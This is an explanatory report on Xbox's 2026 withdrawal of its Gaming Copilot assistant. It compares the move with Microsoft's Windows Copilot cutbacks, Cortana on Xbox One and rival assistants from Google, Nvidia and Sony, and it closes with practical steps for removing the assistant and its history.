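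By October, Brandon Stirrup, a business strategist at Xbox, was saying more bluntly that the games industry was already using AI despite players' hostility to it, Hales (2026) reports in *We're using AI*. Stirrup claimed to be risking the sack for telling a truth "that nobody wants you to know". Stirrup's account supports the sceptical reading of the industry as a whole, though Sharma had openly praised her studios' use of AI four months earlier.

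### How people received the decision

Most of the published reaction was favourable. ScreenHub found many Xbox players calling the decision "great" and sharing memes celebrating the assistant's end. Pure Xbox called it "a great choice". Aftermath approved of it, along with the Game Pass price cut and the end of the "This is an Xbox" advertising campaign. Even Gameranx, which considered it a publicity move, thought it was a good one.

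Critics of the decision mostly worried about what Xbox would do next. Fortune listed the withdrawal among Sharma's quick early moves, and by October the outside experts Herrera interviewed were more interested in whether Xbox still belonged at Microsoft. Joost van Dreunen, a games specialist at New York University, called a consumer games business an "odd condiment" for a company that mainly sells software to other businesses. Some observers wondered whether Nadella had appointed Sharma to prepare Xbox for a sale. Herrera reports nothing connecting the Copilot decision with such a plan, though a business that might leave Microsoft would have less reason to build its consoles around Microsoft's chatbot.

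None of these articles quotes anyone who was sorry to lose the assistant. That fits with low use, but it is weak evidence that nobody valued it. People who disliked Copilot had a reason to celebrate in response to Sharma's post on X, while someone who occasionally asked the phone app what to play next, and liked the answers as much as the Tom's Guide reviewer did, had little reason to argue with them there.

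## How similar assistants fared

In the weeks around Asha Sharma's announcement, Microsoft was also removing Copilot buttons from Windows, and some writers saw both moves as part of one retreat from Copilot. If Microsoft had ordered a company-wide cutback, the Xbox decision would be weak evidence of whether AI help suits games. The assistant is more comparable to Cortana, which Microsoft put on an earlier Xbox and later removed, and to the help that Google, Nvidia and Sony have built for players.

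### What Microsoft removed from Windows

Pavan Davuluri, Microsoft's head of Windows, announced on 20 March 2026 that the company would reduce "unnecessary Copilot entry points" in a letter to volunteer testers titled *Our commitment to Windows quality*. Microsoft would start with Snipping Tool, Photos, Widgets and Notepad. An entry point is a button, icon or menu item that opens an AI feature, so Microsoft could remove one without disabling the feature. Davuluri also promised faster and more reliable software, fewer interruptions and more care about where Copilot appeared.

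Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm that follows the company, thought two events might have prompted the letter. A bad Windows update had broken many PCs and needed two recalls, and holiday sales figures had confirmed that AI features weren't persuading people to buy new PCs. Windows Latest adds a third, Apple's $599 MacBook Neo, which it believes was winning over people fed up with Windows 11. These were mostly PC problems. Of the pressures on the Windows team, only Copilot's bad reputation obviously applied to Xbox too.

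The changes that followed differ in how much they took away from users, and Xbox's two decisions took away more than any of them.

| Change | What went | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Snipping Tool and Photos lost "Ask Copilot", April 2026 | Entry point | Open Copilot and upload the picture |
| Notepad's Copilot icon became "Writing Tools", April 2026 | Name | Use the same AI features |
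| "Ask Copilot" left the taskbar, August 2026 | Entry point, "temporarily" | Open the Copilot app |
| New Surface PCs dropped the "Copilot+ PC" label, September 2026 | Name | Use the same Copilot+ features |
| Xbox began winding down the mobile version, May 2026 | Part of a function | Ask the general Copilot app, probably without their Xbox history |
| Xbox stopped developing the console version, May 2026 | A planned function | Look for help on another device |

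In September 2025, Microsoft (2025) was testing a toolbar in Snipping Tool, the Windows screenshot app, that had an "Ask Copilot" button beside buttons for sharing the image and searching Bing with it. Marcus Ash, who leads the Windows testing programme, reported on 1 May 2026 in Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) that the button had gone from Snipping Tool and Photos. It had saved people a few clicks. Ash described no Copilot change in Widgets, the fourth app on Davuluri's list.

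Notepad lost even less. Its AI features, which summarise, write and rewrite text, stayed "fully functional" under the new label, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft drops Copilot branding from Notepad on Windows 11*. A pen replaced the Copilot icon. Windows Latest (2026) had noted that Microsoft's promise to cut entry points was carefully worded and could mean deleting a button, renaming it or moving it deeper into the settings. The change made the button's purpose clearer but did nothing for people who didn't want AI in Notepad at all.

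Ask Copilot was a search box on the Windows 11 taskbar that could chat as well as find apps and files. Few people had it, and most of them were business customers. In August, a few months after dropping support for it in the consumer app, Microsoft announced that it was "temporarily disabling" the box to update it and act on feedback. Windows Central's *Microsoft disables Windows 11's new "Ask Copilot" Taskbar feature* notes that the company didn't say what the feedback was. A simpler explanation is that Microsoft was merging its consumer and business Copilot apps, and the search box depended on the old ones.

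Microsoft introduced "Copilot+ PC" in 2024 as a label for computers with a chip suited to running AI models. In September, the Copilot name began to disappear from hardware. Giret reported in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand* (2026) that Microsoft did not use the label to market its newest Surface computers and that other PC makers were dropping it too. A Microsoft executive confirmed to Bowden (2026), in *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*, that the new machines would still support every Copilot+ feature.

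After each of these four changes, people could still do the same things another way. The console cancellation removed a planned feature that had no substitute, because no other Microsoft product promised to help players on the television. The loss of the mobile version falls in between. Players can still type the same questions into Microsoft's general Copilot app on the same phone. The main losses are that they have to name the game and no longer get the answers about achievements and subscriptions.

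### Whether Xbox was part of a wider retreat

A few days after Sharma's post, Windows Latest argued that Microsoft was giving up on Copilot as a consumer product and moving it into offices. Ash's progress report came out four days before Sharma's announcement, which fits that argument. Their colleague Davuluri's reasoning was also similar to Sharma's. Davuluri wanted Copilot only where it was "genuinely useful", and Sharma later said that AI in Xbox had to solve a problem. Jacob Andreou, the head of Copilot, publicly endorsed her decision, then deleted his post.

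Sonali Yadav promised the console version on 12 March, eight days before Davuluri's letter. If Microsoft had already decided to pull Copilot back from consumers, Xbox was still planning to bring it to consoles. Microsoft could have told Xbox to change course in the next few weeks, but Sharma described the decision as Xbox's own, and no published document contradicts her.

Although Xbox withdrew Copilot, Microsoft's workplace version grew from the 15 million paid seats that Foley reported in January 2026 to more than 20 million by the spring. On a call with investors on 29 July, Microsoft (2026) put the figure at over 30 million. That was double the number six months earlier, but still only about one in fifteen of the commercial subscribers the company had counted in January.

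In October, Microsoft gave no new total. Satya Nadella said that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, as Millward reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Those rates are hard to interpret without a total. The seat count is firmer evidence, though it measures what employers buy. An employer that pays for 50,000 seats has decided that Copilot helps with office work, but its staff may not have been consulted. Strong sales to businesses are compatible with Windows Latest's claim that consumers didn't want Copilot.

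Microsoft's plans are stronger evidence against that claim than its sales are. In July, Nadella told investors that a single "super app" would combine Copilot's functions for both consumers and businesses. Two days later, in Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), Davuluri named voice as a new priority, to make it easier to talk to everyday apps. In late September, Endicott described Copilot in *Microsoft's big week* (2026) as more important than ever, even as the Copilot+ label faded.

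Microsoft seems to have been cutting the number of places where people ran into Copilot while putting more into the main app. The withdrawal from phones fits that pattern, because phones can run the main app, which the gaming app largely duplicated. Cancelling the console version fits less well, because the console had no main app to duplicate.

Xbox therefore probably made its decision separately from the changes in Windows. Both divisions faced customers who were tired of Copilot, and Andreou's group was willing to accept its removal in both places. That would explain the timing without an order from Microsoft's top management. Evidence that his group had asked Xbox to drop the assistant would make a shared plan much more likely.

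### Cortana on Xbox One

Xbox had withdrawn a Microsoft assistant once before. In 2014, Microsoft launched Cortana, a voice assistant named after an AI character in the Halo games. Microsoft (2015) then announced that Cortana would come to the Xbox One, the predecessor of the Series X and Series S. Players would be able to use their voice to invite friends to a game or save a recording of their play, of whatever length they chose.

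Cortana came to Xbox later than the autumn date Microsoft had suggested. In June 2016, Microsoft announced a test that would begin in the United States and five European countries (Microsoft, 2016). The general release came with that summer's update, according to The Next Web (2019). Players activated Cortana by saying "Hey Cortana", which the console was supposed to recognise more easily than the older command, "Xbox".

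Xbox players could talk to Cortana through a headset for about three years. In July 2019, Xbox announced that it would remove this feature because it was moving "from on-console experiences to cloud-based assistant experiences", according to Xbox Wire's *New Approaches to Home and Xbox Voice Commands*. Players could still control the console through Cortana or Amazon's Alexa on another device, such as a phone or smart speaker. Some testers lost headset access that week, and Xbox planned to remove it for everyone in the autumn. The same update temporarily disabled dictation for the on-screen keyboard, which even people who never used Cortana might have relied on.

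Windows Central's *Does Cortana have a future on Xbox One?* described Cortana as often slow and inaccurate, with delays while the console waited for a server, though Xbox itself did not say that Cortana had worked badly. Many of Cortana's improvements reached only the United States. The site found Alexa faster and more capable, and noted that Microsoft was turning Cortana towards office work.

The Xbox One's older, simpler voice commands, which used the Kinect camera and microphone accessory, kept working after Cortana left, according to GamesRadar+'s *Xbox One's latest UI redesign scales back Cortana*. For tasks like these, an assistant has to improve on a controller button that works instantly every time. Cortana had trouble doing that, and any delay or mistake was immediately obvious.

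Gaming Copilot's job, unlike Cortana's, was to give advice. Players can't get advice by pressing a button, and they will wait longer for a good answer about a boss fight than for the console to switch on. Cortana's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether players want advice. It is better evidence about what can go wrong when Microsoft builds an assistant for PCs and phones and then extends it to a console. Both assistants came to Xbox that way, and in both cases Microsoft was turning its attention to office work by the time Xbox dropped the assistant.

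Cortana's removal from Xbox turned out to be an early step in a general withdrawal. Andrew Shuman, who ran Cortana's engineering, told Windows Central in 2019 that "Cortana is not dead", but Microsoft closed Cortana's phone apps in 2021 and its Windows app in 2023. Copilot is in a much stronger position, with tens of millions of paid seats that Cortana never had. Still, Microsoft's assurances in 2019 were a poor guide to Cortana's future, so its statements about Copilot warrant caution.

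### Google kept building

Google introduced its assistant for players on almost the same timetable as Xbox, but chose to expand it rather than withdraw it. Google previewed Play Games Sidekick in September 2025, the month Xbox began the general release of Gaming Copilot on PC. It started releasing Sidekick on 11 March 2026 at the Game Developers Conference, a day before Yadav's talk there. On 19 May, two weeks after Sharma's post, Google announced that Sidekick would expand worldwide, according to Android Authority's *Google is bringing Android's gaming Sidekick to more users* (2026).

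Sidekick is a panel that opens over a game on an Android phone. The player drags a small handle at the edge of the screen to reach buttons for taking a screenshot, recording, streaming to YouTube and silencing notifications. 9to5Google's *Play Games Sidekick is Gemini Live for Android games* describes another button below these, marked "Start Gemini Live". It starts a conversation with Gemini Live, the spoken version of Google's chatbot, and shares the screen so the player doesn't have to describe the problem. Google promised spoken tips so players wouldn't have to leave the game to look for a walkthrough.

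Google released these features in stages. In March, players got AI-generated tips "based on your gameplay", but Gemini Live was still to come, according to 9to5Google's *Google rolling out Play Games Sidekick and Game Trials* (2026). By September, Sidekick could also offer help from Gemini Live, according to Rao and AssembleDebug's *Google Play Games is giving Sidekick a much-needed activation upgrade* (2026). The tips appear without the player asking, which suits people who would never think of talking to their phone about a game.

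Sidekick works only in supported games from Google's app store, of which there were just over 90 in March. Its features vary from game to game, according to *Play Games Sidekick*, Google's page for developers. Google gave studios a reason to support Sidekick through its Level Up programme, which sets requirements for games and, in some markets, including the United States, rewards standout games with lower fees. Google scheduled the first requirements, covering Sidekick and achievements, for July 2026, according to *Google Play Updated for Users, Developers*. Gaming Copilot needed no support from studios, so it was available in more games, but Xbox had less chance to get accurate facts from the people who made them.

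By October 2026, Sidekick had reached more than 285 million users and was still rolling out to certain devices, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Google Play is adding a raft of new discovery, curation and AI* (2026). That is nearly a quarter of the 1.2 billion players Google counts. The figure covers the whole panel, and "reached" may only mean that the handle appeared on someone's screen. It doesn't show how many people used Gemini Live, which would be 2.85 million if 1% of those reached had ever started it, or 57 million if 20% had.

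Google reported that a feature that suggests apps inside the Gemini chatbot led to more than 6 million installs in its first two months, before all Gemini users had it. The feature overlaps with Gaming Copilot, where finding something to play made up a quarter of use. Installs are better evidence than a count of people who saw a button, because they show that people acted on a suggestion. But the figure includes apps that aren't games, and some people would have installed the apps anyway.

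Google was still adding features to Sidekick in late October, when it introduced a way to save the previous 30 seconds of play (Gangwar, *Android's Sidekick gaming overlay gets the video capture feature*, 2026). It was also changing Ask Play, an assistant in its app store, to answer some questions with a link to the relevant moment in a video. This could suit guide makers better than Gaming Copilot did, because the player ends up watching the guide.

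All this shows that Google thinks game help is worth the investment, but not that players agree. Google also has other reasons to continue. Sidekick also displays offers and rewards, and Google promises studios "increased monetization" on its developer page, so the panel could pay for itself even if hardly anyone asked it a question.

### Nvidia's PC helper and Sony's patent

In June 2024, Nvidia, which makes graphics cards, demonstrated an assistant called G-Assist answering a player's questions about the survival game Ark: Survival Ascended. The narrower version Nvidia released in March 2025 could measure a game's frame rate, recommend and change settings, and control the lighting on some keyboards. Players who wanted to ask about a game itself could install an add-on that passed questions to Google's Gemini.

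G-Assist ran on the player's own graphics card, so its basic functions didn't need Nvidia's servers or send them pictures of the game. At first it needed a desktop card with 12 gigabytes of memory, which ruled out many gaming PCs. In August 2025 Nvidia released a smaller version that needed 6 gigabytes, but G-Assist was still an experimental feature.

Nvidia designed G-Assist for tasks whose results software can check. If a player asks for a smoother picture, G-Assist can measure the frame rate before and after changing a setting. Such measurements reduce the need to guess, and might have kept Gaming Copilot from giving Gizmodo's reporter poor settings advice. However, G-Assist is poor evidence of whether players want hints, because Nvidia left them out of the basic product.

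When Yadav announced the console version, Outlook Respawn's *Microsoft Expands Gaming Copilot AI to Xbox Consoles* (2026) compared it to both Sidekick and Sony's "AI Generated Ghost Player". Sidekick was already on people's phones, but Sony's ghost player was only a patent. Companies patent many ideas they never build, often to stop competitors from using them. The patent shows that Sony had considered AI help for players, but it isn't evidence of a rival product that succeeded where Xbox failed.

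Sony's PlayStation 5 launched in 2020 with Game Help, a help system that doesn't use a chatbot. It shows subscribers hints and short videos for their current objective, in games whose developers have provided them, and players can keep a video open beside the game. Game Help covers fewer games than a chatbot and can't answer unexpected questions, but its hints come from people who know the answers. A console version of Gaming Copilot would have had to improve on both Game Help and searching the web on a phone.

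### What nobody has tested

Sidekick avoids the main weaknesses of Xbox's mobile version. It opens over the game instead of on a second device, can see the screen, and offers some tips unprompted. So even if almost nobody used the mobile version, that would not be a good reason to expect Sidekick to fail.

The closest match for Sidekick among Xbox's products is the PC version of Gaming Copilot. Like Sidekick, it sat in a panel with recording and other tools and could see the game. Neither company has published the figures needed to compare the two assistants' rates of use. Similar rates would suggest that players treat this kind of help much the same on phones and PCs. If Sidekick's rate were much higher, Google's tips or its work with studios might explain the difference.

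None of the similar assistants matches the one Sharma cancelled on consoles, which might have watched the game on the television and given advice. Cortana ran on a console but mostly carried out commands. Game Help runs on one but can't hold a conversation, and Sidekick and G-Assist run on other devices. The evidence against Gaming Copilot therefore mostly concerns the versions Xbox released, which made basic mistakes and, on phones, couldn't see the game. It is still unknown whether a better version would have appealed to console players. A company could start by testing this in a few games whose studios had supplied the facts, measuring whether players who could ask questions got past obstacles sooner than players who had only the studio's written hints.

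## Carrying out the withdrawal, device by device

Seven months after Asha Sharma said Xbox would begin winding down Gaming Copilot on phones, it is unclear whether the withdrawal is complete. Xbox does not appear to have announced an end date, and no outlet seems to have reported that the assistant has disappeared from the app. The evidence on the other versions is nearly seven months old.

| Device | What Sharma promised | What has happened | Latest evidence |
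|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (Xbox app) | Begin winding it down | Removal unconfirmed, no end date | 5 May 2026 |
| Xbox Series X and Series S | Stop development | Never released; Sharma repeated that she had cancelled it | 4 June 2026 |
| Windows PC (Game Bar) | Nothing | In beta when Sharma posted, later status unconfirmed | 5 May 2026 |
| ROG Xbox Ally | Nothing | Xbox was still advertising it | 13 May 2026 |

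The phone version may have been available for less time than Xbox planned. Xbox had scheduled it for October 2025, but Xbox Wire's *Xbox November Update* (2025) presented it as newly available on 25 November, with its own tab in the app. Anyone who had to wait until then had it for little more than five months before Sharma announced its end. FullCleared's *Xbox CEO Asha Sharma pulls plug on Gaming Copilot* noted in May that Microsoft had not said when it would remove the phone version or whether volunteer testers would lose it first.

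The app's release notes are unlikely to show whether Xbox has removed the Gaming Copilot tab. APKMirror's *What's new in Xbox 2604.1.2* reproduces the notes for an Android version that, judging by its number, dates from April 2026. They mention only bug fixes and better performance, and Xbox could remove the tab in an update with the same description. It has since released newer versions for Android in August and for iPhones in November, and could have removed the tab in those. Dated screenshots of the current app would be better evidence, ideally from several countries, because companies often remove features in stages.

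Sharma's promise is still the only evidence that the console version has been withdrawn, though she would clearly have broken it if a similar assistant appeared on consoles.

Reports disagreed from the first day about the future of the PC version. Neowin's *Microsoft's Gaming Copilot AI is being retired on Xbox* called it unclear. TweakTown's *Microsoft scraps Copilot on Xbox consoles in new business reorientation* said in a summary above the article that Sharma would keep Copilot features on Windows 11. Neowin was right, because Sharma's post did not mention Windows.

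On 13 May, eight days after the post, Xbox's page about handhelds still introduced Gaming Copilot as "your personal gaming sidekick". Xbox may have decided to keep the assistant on handhelds, or it may just not have edited the page. Handhelds run the PC version, so Xbox will probably either keep the assistant on both handhelds and PCs or withdraw it from both.

In August, Microsoft began merging its consumer and workplace Copilot apps and published lists of features it was retiring. Gaming Copilot was not on the lists, but this is only slight evidence that the PC version survived, because the lists covered Microsoft's general chatbot and Xbox ran Gaming Copilot.

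### What a complete withdrawal involves

A company withdrawing an assistant has to warn users, remove the button, shut down the service behind it, deal with old conversations, correct the help pages and suggest an alternative. The only visible step Xbox has taken is a partial warning to users.

Microsoft gave better notice that it was retiring three parts of its general chatbot, including Group Chat, which let several people share a conversation with Copilot. *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* gave 18 August 2026 as the date when accounts would start to change, explained that the timing would vary between accounts, and told people what to save beforehand. Xbox could also have given a useful date for a gradual removal by naming the first day on which anyone might lose the phone version.

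Sharma also gave notice on X, where someone who used the phone app to get past a boss had no particular reason to look. When Microsoft decided to end Copilot on smart TVs, LG put a message on the televisions, as Windows Central's *Microsoft is killing Copilot on all smart TVs* reported on 28 October. LG confusingly wrote both that the feature was "no longer available" and that it "may stop functioning shortly". LG expected support to end before 2027 but had no exact date from Microsoft. Even so, the warning reached people on the device they used. There are no reports of a similar message in the Xbox app.

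Removing the tab and shutting down the service are separate jobs. If Xbox removes the tab first, old copies of the app might still get answers from the service. Xbox probably can't shut everything down while the PC version remains, because the two versions seem to share much of the same system, but it can refuse requests from phones. The best order for users would be to stop new conversations, leave the old ones readable for a few weeks, and then remove the tab.

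Sharma did not say in her post what would happen to players' old conversations with Copilot. If Microsoft's usual 18-month limit applies, the company could keep a conversation held on the day of her post until November 2027. Xbox needed to tell players whether removing Copilot from phones would also delete their history, and how they could get a copy.

Even detailed instructions can mislead people if they contradict each other, as Microsoft's did for Group Chat. In its list of questions about retiring features, Microsoft warned that group messages would not carry over to the updated app, but on another help page it promised that a person's group history would remain, with each group chat turned into an ordinary conversation. Someone who read only the second page might not save messages that they were about to lose.

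Before the withdrawal, Xbox's help pages for Gaming Copilot gave owners of the ROG Xbox Ally conflicting instructions. On the product page, as of December 2025, Xbox told them to hold the Library button to talk to the assistant, but on the handheld page it told them to hold the Command Center button. Xbox should have added a note to the product page in May that the phone version was ending, but it is unclear whether it did.

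### Who needs an alternative

Microsoft's general Copilot app is the obvious replacement for the phone version. Microsoft kept the app's voice feature in the August changes, so players can still ask questions aloud, though they have to download an updated version. Chatting remains free up to a limit.

Some players with disabilities may have relied on Gaming Copilot more than others did. A player with limited use of their hands might find it much easier to press a microphone icon and ask about a boss than to find and scroll through a guide. Someone who has difficulty reading could listen to the answer. These players can use the general app the same way, but they have to explain which game they are playing, a small nuisance for most people but a larger one for someone who finds speaking tiring.

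One advantage of the general chatbot may be that Copilot Vision lets a player point the phone's camera at the television, which apparently wasn't possible with the Xbox version. Microsoft has warned that some features may be temporarily unavailable during the change of apps, so players should test this one before relying on it in a game.

Copilot on smart TVs might have been another substitute, especially for the cancelled console version, but Microsoft is ending the TV version too. According to Windows Central, it could answer questions about what was on the screen, though it is unclear whether this worked with a console plugged into the television.

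Xbox does not appear to have recommended any alternative or published anything on how disabled players used the assistant. It could have asked the phone version's users about this before removing it. Even if only a few hundred people depended on the spoken answers, Xbox could have kept the service open for them a little longer at minimal cost.

### Steps for users

It is best to deal with old conversations and privacy settings before hiding Gaming Copilot, because some of the controls are inside the assistant.

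1. Delete or export the history. To remove single conversations, open Gaming Copilot and select the clock icon. To remove everything, sign in to Microsoft's privacy dashboard with a personal Microsoft account. Go to Privacy > Empower your productivity > Copilot > Your Copilot app activity history > Copilot apps, and choose "Delete all activity history".
2. On a PC, open the Gaming Copilot widget and turn off screenshots under "Capture Settings". Then turn off model training in the privacy settings.
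3. Press the Windows key and G to open Game Bar, find Gaming Copilot in the widgets menu, and turn it off there.
4. On a ROG Xbox Ally, open Armoury Crate SE, the ASUS settings app, and update it to version 2.1.20.0 or later. In the key-mapping menu, look under "Action" and reassign both Gaming Copilot and Push-to-Talk.

The dashboard route comes from Microsoft's *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard*, as it stood in September 2026. The dashboard can also export the history as a file that opens in a spreadsheet. Players who also use the general chatbot should export first, because "Delete all" probably removes their chatbot conversations too. Phone users who want to delete only their gaming conversations should do so while the tab is still there.

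The fourth step is necessary because hiding the widget doesn't change what the handheld's buttons do. The version number and menu names come from the ASUS patch notes that Windows Central published in early 2026. Xbox has named two different buttons, so it is worth holding each one afterwards to see what happens.

Hiding the widget does not uninstall it, and may not stop the network traffic that Kevin Beaumont reported. Removing it completely required PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool named by Tom's Guide, and also removed Game Bar's recording and sound controls. People who don't buy their games from Xbox may have an easier option, which is to uninstall the Xbox PC app. Xbox required that app for Gaming Copilot to work in Game Bar, so uninstalling it should disable the assistant, though Xbox did not list this as a way to turn it off. Game Pass members would lose the app they use to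 download their games.

Some of these instructions may be out of date. The Game Bar steps date from between August 2025 and May 2026. On 5 November, Gilbert (2026) reported in *Xbox PC App Receives Significant Upgrade Starting Today* that Xbox had since started giving volunteer testers a redesigned PC app. The redesign could have moved or removed Gaming Copilot's settings.

The dashboard instructions are newer, but Microsoft was still moving people's chats to the updated Copilot app in September and did not explain whether Gaming Copilot conversations would move too. Anyone who deleted their history before the change may want to check again afterwards. The ASUS steps are the least likely to have been affected because they depend on ASUS's own software, but a later update could have renamed the menu.

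### The AI that stayed

According to Kotaku, Xbox promoted three AI features at the Game Developers Conference in March 2026: Gaming Copilot, Auto Super Resolution (Auto SR) and automatic highlight clips. Xbox had promised the last two for the ROG Xbox Ally X when the handheld went on sale (Xbox Wire, *ROG Xbox Ally and ROG Xbox Ally X Now Available Worldwide*, 2025). Sharma's post did not mention either of them.

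Auto SR can save the graphics chip a lot of work. A 1080p frame has about 2.1 million pixels and a 1440p frame has about 3.7 million, so a chip running a game at 1080p draws only 56% of the pixels in the final 1440p picture, and the AI fills in the rest.

Volunteer testers got Auto SR on the ROG Xbox Ally X on 30 April, five days before Sharma's post. Microsoft's *Windows 11 PC gamers* (2026) promised detail close to 1440p when people connect the handheld to a larger screen. Testers choose when to use Auto SR through Game Bar, which is a good reason to keep Game Bar even if they don't want Gaming Copilot.

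The highlight feature records moments it identifies as worth sharing, such as a win against a difficult boss or a long run of kills in an online match. Testers with the handhelds got it in March. The software has to follow the game while the person plays, which raises some of the same questions as Gaming Copilot's screenshots, including where the analysis happens and how long Microsoft keeps the results. The phone version that Xbox withdrew apparently never monitored gameplay, so removing it did not reduce this kind of monitoring.

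The main evidence that these two features survived is that Xbox had released them shortly before the announcement, which did not include them. Their status in December is unconfirmed, as is the plan to bring Auto SR to consoles. Sharma supported neural rendering, the broader technique that includes Auto SR, in June, so Xbox would likely continue this kind of work.

AI was less prominent when Sharma spoke to all Xbox staff on 6 October. She summed up her plans as "core, content, creation, and connection", according to a transcript obtained by Windows Central (*Xbox CEO Asha Sharma speaks at internal town hall*). AI could be part of any of those, especially creation, but it was not one of the four priorities.

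Sharma also told staff that positive feeling towards the Xbox brand had risen by 30% over the past year and that the business had started to grow again. In the same year, Xbox cut the price of Game Pass, returned to exclusive games and put more money into its consoles. Any of these changes could have improved players' opinion of Xbox more than removing the Copilot tab from the phone app, and Sharma did not give separate figures for their effects.
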